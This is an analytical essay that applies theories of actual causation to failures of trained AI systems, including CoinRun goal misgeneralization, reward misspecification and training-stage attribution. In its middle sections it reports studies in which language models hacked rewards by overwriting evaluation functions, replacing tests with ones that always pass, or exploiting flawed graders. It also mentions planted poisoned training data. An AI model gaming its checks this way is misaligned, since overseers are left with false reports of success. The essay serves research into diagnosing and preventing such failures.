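# Actual Causation and the Failures of Trained AI Systems

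## The parts of a trained system that a failure can be blamed on

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and whatever brought it about, such as a fire and the match that started it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried for decades to define this relation. The question of what caused a particular event also arises when a trained AI system fails. The cause might be the rule that scored the system's behaviour, the situations it was trained on, the way it learns, the behaviour it ended up with, or the circumstances in which somebody used it. Each calls for a different repair. For example, rewriting the scoring rule is wasted effort if the training situations caused the failure.

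### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a score. The agent observes a situation, takes an action, observes the result and continues, often for millions of steps. A *reward function* scores its behaviour during training, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The result is the *learned policy*, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning changes its weights, the very large set of adjustable numbers on which its behaviour depends. Nobody writes the policy by hand, so a failure can't be traced to a faulty line of code in it.

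Developers do choose what surrounds the policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a paper about getting AI systems to report honestly what they know, splits a training strategy into an objective, a procedure for sampling data and a learning algorithm. Any of these can be at fault.

If the reward function rewards behaviour its designers do not want, the fault is *reward misspecification*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers right more often.

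The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent meets in training, with their frequencies. It can cause a failure even when every score is correct, because two different goals may earn the same scores in every training situation. A *proxy* is a goal that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it later. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution available for training. Suppose a program learns to judge whether code is correct from snippets that a human engineer has labelled without a mistake. It may learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would answer. Both goals earn the same scores in training, but they give different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

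When two goals fit the training signal equally well, the learning algorithm's preference between them, its *inductive bias*, helps determine which one the agent acquires. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, consider two settings of a network's weights that both score well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the inductive bias and on random effects such as the starting values of the weights. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect the agent to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or yields reward more often along the way.

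Which features count as simple is harder to say. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), so colour counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape generally counted for more than colour. Inductive bias depends on the particular combination of network, algorithm and environment, so I would not expect one ranking of features to hold for every system.

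ambiguous environment makes the wrong goal possible, and the bias does the rest. Friedl and colleagues prove the first half: if a training strategy may output any capable agent that fits the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges badly from it, then the strategy may output an agent that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere.

A policy that has learned a proxy goal still does well where the proxy and the true goal coincide, so its failure also depends on the deployment situation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) classify levels, meaning individual generated instances of a game or maze. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal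 for the proxy falls well short of the true goal. The failures they study come from training mostly on non-distinguishing levels and then deploying mostly on distinguishing ones.

*Goal misgeneralization* is a failure in which the reward was right in training, but the policy competently pursues a proxy in new situations. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert companion. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they do not count as goal misgeneralization because the agent was not acting competently. The agent did show goal misgeneralization when they replaced the expert with a companion that visited the spheres in the wrong order. It followed this companion skilfully and was repeatedly penalised, even though it could observe the penalties.

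Failures of real systems are harder to sort. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization: training had perhaps included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the training data as well as the intended goal did. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the reward itself may have favoured the tips. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues did not settle the cause. Researchers also still dispute the boundary between misgeneralization and misspecification. Shah and colleagues class underspecified feedback as misgeneralization, while Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*,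 class an underspecified goal as misspecification.

### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which studies how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Touching any of the obstacles in between is fatal. A program generates the levels from random seeds, so an agent cannot rely on memorising a route.

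Langosco and colleagues turned this game into the best-known example of goal misgeneralization. They wanted the agent to pursue the coin, and the reward function was right: it gave 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. After the agent became good at the game, they moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent generally ignored it, got past the obstacles as capably as before, and carried on to the end of the level. Training runs from different random seeds produced the same behaviour.

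"Go right" and "go to the wall" both describe that behavior, and Langosco and colleagues tried to tell them apart. Their agent had an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which guides the actor's learning by estimating how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. The agent had therefore learned two proxies, moving right in the actor and reaching the end of the level in the critic. With a solid wall, the character ends up in the same place either way, so "runs to the wall" is a fair description of the policy.

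An agent trained with the coin always at the right can still pick it up after it is moved. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, trained such an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agent picked up a moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves managed 55.50 per cent. A character running right will pick up a coin in its path whatever its goal, and the agent's small margin over the baseline may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

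### Actual causes and general causes

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts a claim of general causation, about a tendency, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, with a claim about an *actual cause* of one particular event, such as that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year.

Experiments on training mostly support general claims. For example, agents trained on levels where the coin is always at the wall tend to learn to run to the wall, and the failure becomes rarer when researchers vary the coin's position. An investigator usually has to explain why one agent missed one coin in one level. The general claim helps her but does not settle this question. Either a flawed reward or a set of such levels can produce wall-running, but that doesn't show which of them produced it in this agent, or whether both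 did. An unlucky set of starting weights could also be an actual cause of one agent's failure even if such weights rarely make agents fail.

### A small model of the failure

To determine what did cause an outcome, and not just what could have, theories of actual causation need a precise description of how the parts of a case depend on one another. They usually use a *structural causal model*, which consists of variables and equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. Halpern separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous variables, whose values the equations determine. Each equation works in only one direction. If X = U + Y, then raising Y raises X, but setting X directly does not change Y. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and recomputing the variables that depend on it.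 If the model has no feedback loops, each setting of the exogenous variables gives exactly one solution.

Six variables are enough for CoinRun, each with the value 0 or 1.

| Variable | Value 1 | Value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R (reward function) | pays for reaching the wall instead of the coin | pays for the coin |
| D (training distribution) | the coin is always at the wall | the coin's position varies |
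| B (inductive bias) | learning favours "go right" when both goals fit | learning favours the coin |
| P (learned policy) | runs to the wall | goes for the coin |
| T (deployment situation) | the coin is somewhere else | the coin is at the wall |
| F (failure) | the agent misses the coin | the agent gets it |

Two equations connect them:

P = R or (D and B)

F = P and T

So a policy can learn to run to the wall in two ways. The reward function may reward running there, or the training levels may leave the goal ambiguous while the inductive bias favors the wall. The agent fails if it runs to the wall and the coin is not there. Halpern allows only endogenous variables as causes, so R, D, B and T are also endogenous. Each gets its value from an exogenous variable that represents things like the designers' decisions or the choice of network.

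The model simplifies the experiments in several places. The equation for F assumes that the runner always misses a moved coin. The replication contradicts this, so T = 1 has to mean that the coin lies out of the runner's way. The equation for P assumes that a flawed reward teaches wall-running whatever the learner's bias. But while the coin is at the wall, a coin-seeking policy also earns the reward for reaching the wall, so a learner with a strong enough bias toward coins might learn the intended behaviour from the flawed reward.

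D has only two values, but the share of distinguishing levels in real training data can vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1, that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and that training stops at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at that policy. D = 0 must therefore mean that the coin's position varies often enough to rule out such a policy. B includes the effect of the random starting weights as well as the bias itself. This is acceptable for CoinRun because different seeds consistently produced the same behaviour.

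### Three cases

Case 1 is what happened in CoinRun. The reward was right (R = 0), the coin always lay at the wall during training (D = 1), learning favoured "go right" (B = 1), and someone then moved the coin (T = 1). The equations give P = 0 or (1 and 1) = 1, and F = 1.

Case 2 is the same except that the designers also get the reward function wrong and reward reaching the wall, so R = D = B = T = 1. Again P = 1 and F = 1, but now both routes to wall-running are in place, and either would have been enough. This is *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes operate and each is sufficient for the outcome. InstructGPT would be a real example if the ratings used to train it favoured harmful answers and its training questions also left the goal ambiguous.

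Case 3 has the same four starting values and a different history. Training runs in two phases. In the opening phase the flawed reward pays for the wall, and the agent learns to run there. The developers then notice the mistake, correct the reward and continue training, but on levels in which the coin always lies at the wall. Those levels could have taught wall-running by themselves. They have nothing left to teach, because the agent already does it. Two further variables record this, H for wall-running that the opening phase taught and G for wall-running that the later phase taught:

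H = R

G = D and B and not H

P = H or G

With R = D = B = T = 1, H is 1, G is 0, P is 1 and F is 1. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the outcome and thereby stops a backup from producing it. In the standard example from philosophy, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's equally well-aimed rock flies through the space where the bottle was.

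| Case | R | D | B | T | H | G | P | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CoinRun | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Overdetermination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Preemption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Substituting H and G into the last equation of case 3 gives P = R or (D and B), the equation of case 2, so the two models produce the same policy for every combination of reward, levels and bias. They differ only in what happens during training. An investigator who has only the training settings and the finished agent therefore cannot tell them apart. She would need a copy of the agent saved between the phases.

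Brown and Young supply the closest experimental evidence for a history like case 3. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, 96 of them in two stages with a goal object for each, and then observed which objects the agents chose in unfamiliar mazes. The values agents learned in the first stage persisted through the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, agents valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise would have. Existing values hindered the learning of new ones, which is roughly what "not H" represents in the equation for G.

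The match is loose, though. The inhibition was partial, while in the model it is total, and each agent came from a single random seed. Brown and Young also fitted a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, and a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. Order effects are real in their data but explain a fairly small part of the variation.

### Changing the training or changing the policy

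All three cases leave open what it means to change something and see whether the failure goes away. There are two quite different ways to do it.

One is to change the reward function, the levels or the learning algorithm, train a new policy from scratch, and put it in the same deployment situation. In the model this means setting R, D or B to another value and computing P from the same equation. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a series of posts on causal models and AI safety, build this idea into their diagrams by adding "mechanism" nodes, which represent how each variable depends on its causes. They link one mechanism to another if changing the first and retraining would change the second. If the human raters had rewarded different behaviour, training would have produced different weights, so a link runs from the raters' feedback policy to the network's internals. No link runs from the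 feedback policy to the way the internals generate behaviour, because that stays the same whatever the raters do.

The other way is to leave the training as it was and change the finished policy by editing its weights, switching off a component or swapping in another network. In the causal model, this replaces the equation for P with a fixed value. R, D and B keep their values because they describe the past. Changing the reward function at this stage does not affect a frozen policy, because the policy no longer receives updates from it. The exception is an agent that receives the reward as an input, as the sphere-visiting agent did.

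An investigator can retrain the system to learn about what the developers might have done differently, or change the trained policy to learn about the system they now have. A new training run can cost as much as the original, and because its starting weights are random, it yields only one of the policies that the changed set-up might have produced. Editing the finished network is usually cheaper, but it may disturb behaviour that the investigator did not mean to change.

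Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, falls between the two. Shah and colleagues use it to define competence: a model is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with the training needed to learn the task from scratch. Like training, fine-tuning has its own reward and data, but it starts from the finished policy and leaves the original reward, levels and bias unchanged. It therefore counts as a change to P in the causal model.

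## The but-for test: would the failure have happened without this reward or this data?

An investigator who retrains a system or edits its finished policy wants to know whether the failure would have happened anyway. Courts have long asked the same question about accidents. Under the but-for test, an event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it.

In an English case from the late 1960s, Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital, three night watchmen went to a hospital because they were vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine them and sent word that they should go home and see their own doctors. One of them died of arsenic poisoning some hours later. The court found the doctor negligent but did not hold the hospital liable for the death, because the man would have died even with prompt treatment.

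David Lewis gave the idea its best-known theoretical form in "Causation" (1973). On his account, one event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other. To judge this, Lewis considers the possible worlds most like ours in which the earlier event is absent and asks whether the later event is absent too. In those worlds, history runs as it actually did until just before the earlier event, and then a small departure removes it. So if we suppose that the agent had learned a different policy, we still suppose that its designers chose the same reward. Fixing a variable in a structural causal model works the same way, since everything upstream keeps its value.

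Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences links them, even when the last event does not depend directly on the first. This matters for case 3.

The but-for test is useful partly because it needs only one comparison and no theory of how the network works inside. Researchers can also run it as an experiment, by changing one ingredient, retraining and looking for the failure. Many make no causal claims until someone has done this. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of language models that reach correct answers to science questions by shortcuts, suggests that reinforcement learning on final answers teaches this habit, because guessing and checking always gets more reward than giving up. The paper makes no causal claim and names a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. A positive result also suggests a repair. If the agent would have learned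 to get the coin from varied levels, developers can fix the failure by varying the levels.

### Verdicts on the three cases

In case 1, the CoinRun failure itself, setting D to 0 gives P = 0 or (0 and 1) = 0, so the agent gets the coin. Setting B to 0 does the same. If T is set to 0, the agent still runs to the wall, but the coin is there, so the agent gets it. Changing R from 0 to 1 makes no difference, because the agent runs to the wall either way.

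In case 2 the designers reward running to the wall and also train on one-sided levels. If they correct only the reward, P = 0 or (1 and 1) = 1. If they vary only the levels, P = 1 or (0 and 1) = 1. The but-for test gives the same verdicts in case 3, but for a different reason. Without the flawed reward, H falls to 0 and G rises to 1, because the agent now learns in the later phase what it did not learn in the opening phase. Without the one-sided levels, H is still 1.

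| Is it a but-for cause of the failure? | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (reward function) | no | no | no |
| D (training distribution) | yes | no | no |
| B (inductive bias) | yes | no | no |
| P (learned policy) | yes | yes | yes |
| T (deployment situation) | yes | yes | yes |

The test gives odd verdicts on case 2. The designers made two mistakes, either of which was enough to cause the failure, and the test counts neither as a cause. In 1920 a Minnesota court faced the same problem in a case where a fire from a railway engine had merged with another fire before reaching a man's property. The court ruled that the railway could be liable if its fire had been a substantial factor in the damage, even though the other fire might have done the same damage alone.

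The test is still accurate about single repairs in case 2, since correcting the reward alone would not help. But this result does not show that the reward was fine. Suppose a team corrects the reward, retrains, sees the same failure and decides that the old reward was not a problem. If the team goes back to that reward and later varies the levels, the agent will still run to the wall.

Under Lewis's account, a chain of dependence might make the reward a cause in case 3. H depends on R, and F depends on P, so the chain needs only a link from H to P. The model has no such link, because setting H to 0 switches G on and leaves P at 1. But the model treats the whole later phase as one block. If we divide that phase into single updates, each state of the agent depends on the one before it. An agent that was not running to the wall at all at one update would not be doing so at the next, because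 a single update teaches very little. These small links form a chain from the opening phase to the finished policy, so the flawed reward counts as a cause. The result therefore depends on how finely we divide the training.

Case 3 also assumes that wall-running learned early survives any later training. If the later levels had varied the coin's position under a corrected reward, the agent might have unlearned wall-running, and D would then be a but-for cause. Experiments on language models, described below, show that such unlearning happens in some models but not in others.

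P is a but-for cause in every column because F = P and T, so the agent cannot fail without a wall-running policy. In real systems too, the reward function, the training data and the learning algorithm usually affect later behaviour only through the weights, so better weights would prevent the failure whichever of them caused it. The exception is a task that no policy could do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention that some of their test mazes are unsolvable, and the policy is not to blame for failures there. Otherwise the policy is a but-for cause of nearly every failure, so identifying it as a cause does not distinguish the three cases. An engineer who has to stop the failure today may well start with P, but anyone who wants to know what went wrong in training has to choose among R, D and B. T also passes the test in every column. Developers can use it to identify which situations to avoid,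 but it does not explain how the agent came to fail in them.

### Retraining with different levels

Langosco and colleagues ran the but-for test on D. They trained CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin lay in a random place. They counted how often an agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and separately how often it died or got stuck, which would have indicated poor skill. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the levels made agents much better at pursuing it, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level. Agents trained on these levels went on to find coins anywhere.

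Both results support the verdict on case 1, because the reward stayed the same and the failure went away when the levels changed. How much the levels must change depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner and then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

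Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured what share of training levels must distinguish the true goal from a proxy to keep an agent from learning the proxy. They built three small grid worlds in which a mouse could learn a proxy: going to a corner where the cheese usually lay, going to a dish that usually held the cheese, or collecting more keys than it needed to open the available chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which the proxy and the true goal lead to different behaviour, from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. They also trained agents on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels, then tested all the agents on distinguishing levels. Agents given standard training, which samples levels at random from a fixed mixture, learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1 per cent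 was enough to prevent this.

Whether one-sided training data is a but-for cause depends on which alternative it is compared with. If the developers of the corner game had made 1 per cent of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, the mouse would still have learned the wrong goal.

The same study shows that the choice of training method can also be a but-for cause. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with methods that favour levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it falls far short of the best possible score. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels, so these methods make it practise on them more often. In the corner game, all these methods avoided the failure at 1 per cent. In the small model, this change belongs partly under D, because it alters which levels the agent trains on.

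These methods did not always help. When no distinguishing levels existed, they had nothing to select unless they could create some by editing other levels. In the key game, a method that estimated the best possible score from the agent's own attempts did worse than standard training. Agents rarely scored well on the distinguishing levels by luck, so the estimate was probably too low to flag those levels as worth practising.

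### A correct reward on one-sided data

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) tests whether language models show the same pattern. Mishra and colleagues turned school maths problems into four-option questions and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on them, with several random seeds. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set and could be any of the four options in the other. The questions, options and reward were otherwise identical, and the reward was correct on every example. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

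Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67 per cent after training on shuffled answers and chose option A 33 per cent of the time. After training on the one-sided set, it scored about 26 per cent, close to chance, and chose A 99 per cent of the time. Many of its wrong answers did not come from bad arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues used another language model to identify questions where the reasoning supported the correct answer but the chosen option was wrong. These made up about 11 per cent of questions after shuffled training and 43 per cent after one-sided training.

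This closely matches case 1, since the two training sets differed only in the position of the answers. But the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy on the same one-sided data, so that data was not enough to cause the failure. The failure also depended on the learner, consistent with "D and B".

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more updates on shuffled answers. The results bear on case 3, where a model forms a habit early and then trains further. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of answers that contradicted correct reasoning fell from 66 per cent to about 1 per cent. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered only partly, and two of its training runs still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on unrelated general-knowledge questions. If the early habit in case 3 would fade as it did in Qwen2.5-3B, the later levels are a but-for cause after all, because more varied levels would have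 removed it.

The result also weakens the argument that the but-for test shows how to repair a failure. If the developers had shuffled the answers from the start, Qwen2.5-1.5B would not have learned to favour A so strongly, but shuffling them afterwards did not fully remove this preference.

### Retraining with a different reward

R can be tested the same way, by holding the data fixed and changing the reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes models trained on the same tasks with and without a loophole, such as a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer or a flaw in the program that checks it. The paper also applies a but-for test to single responses, counting a response as a hack only if it would have failed without the loophole. It tests this by supplying a wrong hint or scoring the response with a sound checker. This comes closer than retraining to a claim about one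 particular event, because the policy stays the same.

*Steering RL Training*, a post on preventing reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task), trained a small Qwen model on a coding task in which it could overwrite the function that evaluated its code. The model found the loophole after 80 to 100 of its 200 training steps, and eventually tried to overwrite the function in nearly every answer, even when its code was correct. An answer with both correct code and an overwritten function is a small case of overdetermination, since either one would have earned the reward. Under the per-response test, such an answer would not count as a hack, although the model did tamper with the function.

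*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini whose grader did not detect edited tests was hacking about 80 per cent of the time by the end of training, while a baseline version attempted it close to 0 per cent of the time. If the two versions differed only in their graders, the flaw in the reward was a but-for cause of the hacking.

A flawed reward does not always produce hacking, though. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that holds its solution and the file that tests it, and it gets the reward whenever the test passes. The researchers trained eight models directly on this reward. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the real task.

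They then added a stage before reinforcement learning, in which the models learned to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. About 1.2 per cent of those solutions cheated. After this stage, all the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat for the first time, and both cheated more than 96 per cent of the time in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

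The causal structure therefore differs between learners. For Qwen2.5-3B, the flawed reward was enough, and the imitation stage was not a but-for cause. Qwen2.5-7B failed only with both the flawed reward and the imitation stage, so both were but-for causes. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither produced the failure. The small model's equation, P = R or (D and B), cannot represent a reward and a data set that cause a failure only together.

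Removing the imitation stage also takes away thousands of honest solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cheating solutions alone. Khalifa and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on three small models, using 2,000 solutions each time, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent cheated. Cheating started later in the models that had seen the smallest share. In Llama 3.2 3B, the cheating rate ended near 80 per cent with all three shares, so a smaller share would have delayed the failure without preventing it.

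The form of the cheating may give further evidence of its source. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the imitation stage, almost always replaced the test with one that always passes. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the reward alone, changed the target number instead. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the cheating examples taught a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to cheat. If that is right, an investigator might be able to tell from how a system fails which of two sufficient causes was at work, even when the but-for test identifies neither as a cause. However, the two models differ in size, which may explain part of the difference in how they cheated.

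### Reward hacking that grows under correct labels

In case 1 a correct reward is not a cause of the failure, and the data and the learner are to blame. The 2025 post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* complicates this. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with one wrong test, and a system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the wrong ones. It did so 28 per cent of the time. The researchers threw out every such solution, checked the rest by hand, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions without that system prompt.

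The fine-tuned model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When it was trained without changing the prompt, it cheated less. The difference seems to come from the reasoning before each answer. The answers were honest, but half of the reasoning texts included mentions of the tests, and about a third included a stated intention to pass them. Training on this reasoning taught the model to think about passing tests, and some of that thinking later ended in cheating.

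The problems used in training and testing came from the same distribution, so one-sided data, as in case 1, does not explain the failure either. With R = 0 and D = 0, the small causal model predicts no failure. One way to accommodate the result is to count the reasoning as part of what the training signal rewards. The signal was then flawed because it reinforced thoughts about cheating, and R may be a but-for cause. The other way is to let R cover only the scoring of final answers and add a variable for the prompt under which the model wrote its training examples. The reward is then not flawed, and the change of prompt is a but-for cause.

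I think the first description is more useful to a developer because it directs attention to everything that training reinforces. But it rests on the guess that the reasoning caused the failure. The obvious test is to train on the answers alone, which the authors agreed with commenters would be valuable.

The experiment is also limited as a model of what happens elsewhere. It used 146 training examples and fine-tuning on selected answers, with no reinforcement learning. The same training made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. According to the paper, this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack rewards today. The experiment does show that training can contribute to cheating even when the final answers are labeled correctly.

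*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that collects a model's answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them as if they were responses to prompts that permit it. The model learns less of the misbehaviour that the flawed training signal mistakenly reinforces, even though the signal stays the same. Developers could instead have corrected the signal. The flawed reward and the ordinary way of prompting can therefore both be but-for causes of the same failure, because changing either can prevent it.

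### Removing a stage of training

Large models are trained in several stages, and repeating them to find out which one caused a failure takes a lot of compute. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating, without retraining, how the model's behaviour would have differed if the updates from one stage had not occurred and all the other updates had gone ahead. This is the but-for test with a training stage as the candidate cause, except that it estimates the size of the effect instead of giving a yes or no answer.

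Suppose that training consists of K updates. The method needs a record of the run that includes the weights θ and a velocity v at each update. The velocity carries over part of the previous updates. The first question is what would have happened if the developers had skipped only update t. The immediate effect needs no estimate, since it is the difference between the recorded values just after the update and just before it.

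This difference then changes all the later updates, because the model would have computed each of them from slightly different weights. If δθ and δv are the differences at one update, the method estimates the differences at the next as

δv′ = μ δv + (H + λ) δθ

δθ′ = δθ − η δv′

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, μ is the share of the velocity that carries over, and λ is how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero. The matrix H describes how the slope of the training loss changes with the weights. Repeating the calculation up to update K gives E, the estimated effect of update t on the final weights.

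The last step turns the change in weights into a change in behaviour. Let γ be a measure of how the model does on some example, such as the log-probability it gives to the right answer. The estimated effect of update t is the slope of γ at the final weights multiplied by E:

effect of update t = ∇γ · E

The effect of a stage is the sum of the effects of its updates. E does not depend on the example, so the investigator can compute it once and reuse it for each new question about the model.

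The method assumes that the run without the stage would have stayed close to the actual run. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error. This limit grows with the square of the stage's immediate effect on the weights and velocity, and exponentially with the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. Late stages should therefore be easier to judge than early ones.

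To check the estimates, they retrained models with one stage skipped and compared the measured effects with the estimated ones on a sample of test examples. On handwritten digits the average correlation was about 0.95. The table gives the correlations on three harder data sets, where training had three stages.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
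| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The results on faces fit the prediction that later stages are easier, but the results on X-rays do not. When adapted to stages, an older method that traces the effects of single training examples did worse in eight of the nine comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also used the method to find when in training a model picks up a misleading cue. In the face data, blonde hair is correlated with gender, and in the comments, words for race, gender or religion are correlated with toxicity. They divided training into ten stages, estimated how much each one helped the model predict the misleading feature, and retrained without the stages that had the strongest effects. For the faces, the log-likelihood of the gender label fell by 0.113 when they skipped the two stages that most encouraged the cue, and rose by 0.086 when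 they skipped the stage that most discouraged it. Results for the comments went in the same direction.

So a developer can use the scores to find stages worth changing, but not to work out what was wrong with a stage, because skipping one removes its reward, its data and its updates together. The experiments also used classifiers trained on fixed batches of examples. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour generates much of its training data, so skipping an early stage would also change what the agent sees later, and the estimator has no term for this.

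### Stages that can stand in for one another

In Case 3, removing one phase at a time misleads the investigator. The agent learns to run to the wall in the opening phase, and if that phase is skipped, it learns to do so in the later one. Removing either phase alone therefore seems to have no effect, although the agent would never have learned to run there without at least one of them.

Suppose the fully trained agent runs to the wall with probability 0.95, and this falls to 0.94 without the opening phase, 0.93 without the later phase, and 0.05 without either. Removing one phase lowers the probability by only 0.01 or 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.90.

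A better estimator would not help, because even perfect retraining would produce the same small numbers. Applying the estimator to both phases together does not help either. It adds up the effects of individual updates, so if its estimates for the single phases are accurate, it gives 0.03 for the pair. This is 0.87 too low because each phase makes the other unnecessary, which a sum of separate effects cannot represent.

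Zhang and colleagues came close to this situation when they planted poisoned images in a training set to give the model a hidden fault. The method could pick out the poisoned batches when there were few of them, but it did less well when the researchers spread the poison evenly, because every batch then contained some and none stood out. Their comment data may also involve redundancy. Eight of the ten stages encouraged the misleading cue, and the researchers skipped the top three together.

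Retraining without each group of stages would reveal redundant causes, but ten stages have 1,023 possible groups, and few developers could pay for that many runs. In the small model the search is easy. Correcting the reward removes the failure in cases 2 and 3 if the levels are also varied or the inductive bias is also changed. But these results are the same for both cases, even though in case 3 the flawed reward caused the failure and the levels were only a backup cause. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to remove the reward while holding fixed that the later phase taught nothing.

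## Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first, most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. But both throws fail the but-for test, because if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, and if Billy had not thrown, Suzy's still would have.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but applied it in a different situation. In a situation, or *contingency*, where Billy never throws, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, so the outcome depends on her throw. They published a definition based on this idea in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again on his own in 2015.

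The same move works for Billy, though. If we imagine that Suzy never threw, the outcome depends on him. With only three variables, ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), and the equation BS = ST or BT, the two children are interchangeable, and no definition could separate them. Halpern and Pearl therefore added two variables for whose rock hits the bottle, SH and BH:

SH = ST

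BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. The children now differ in the model because Billy's rock did not hit.

### The three conditions

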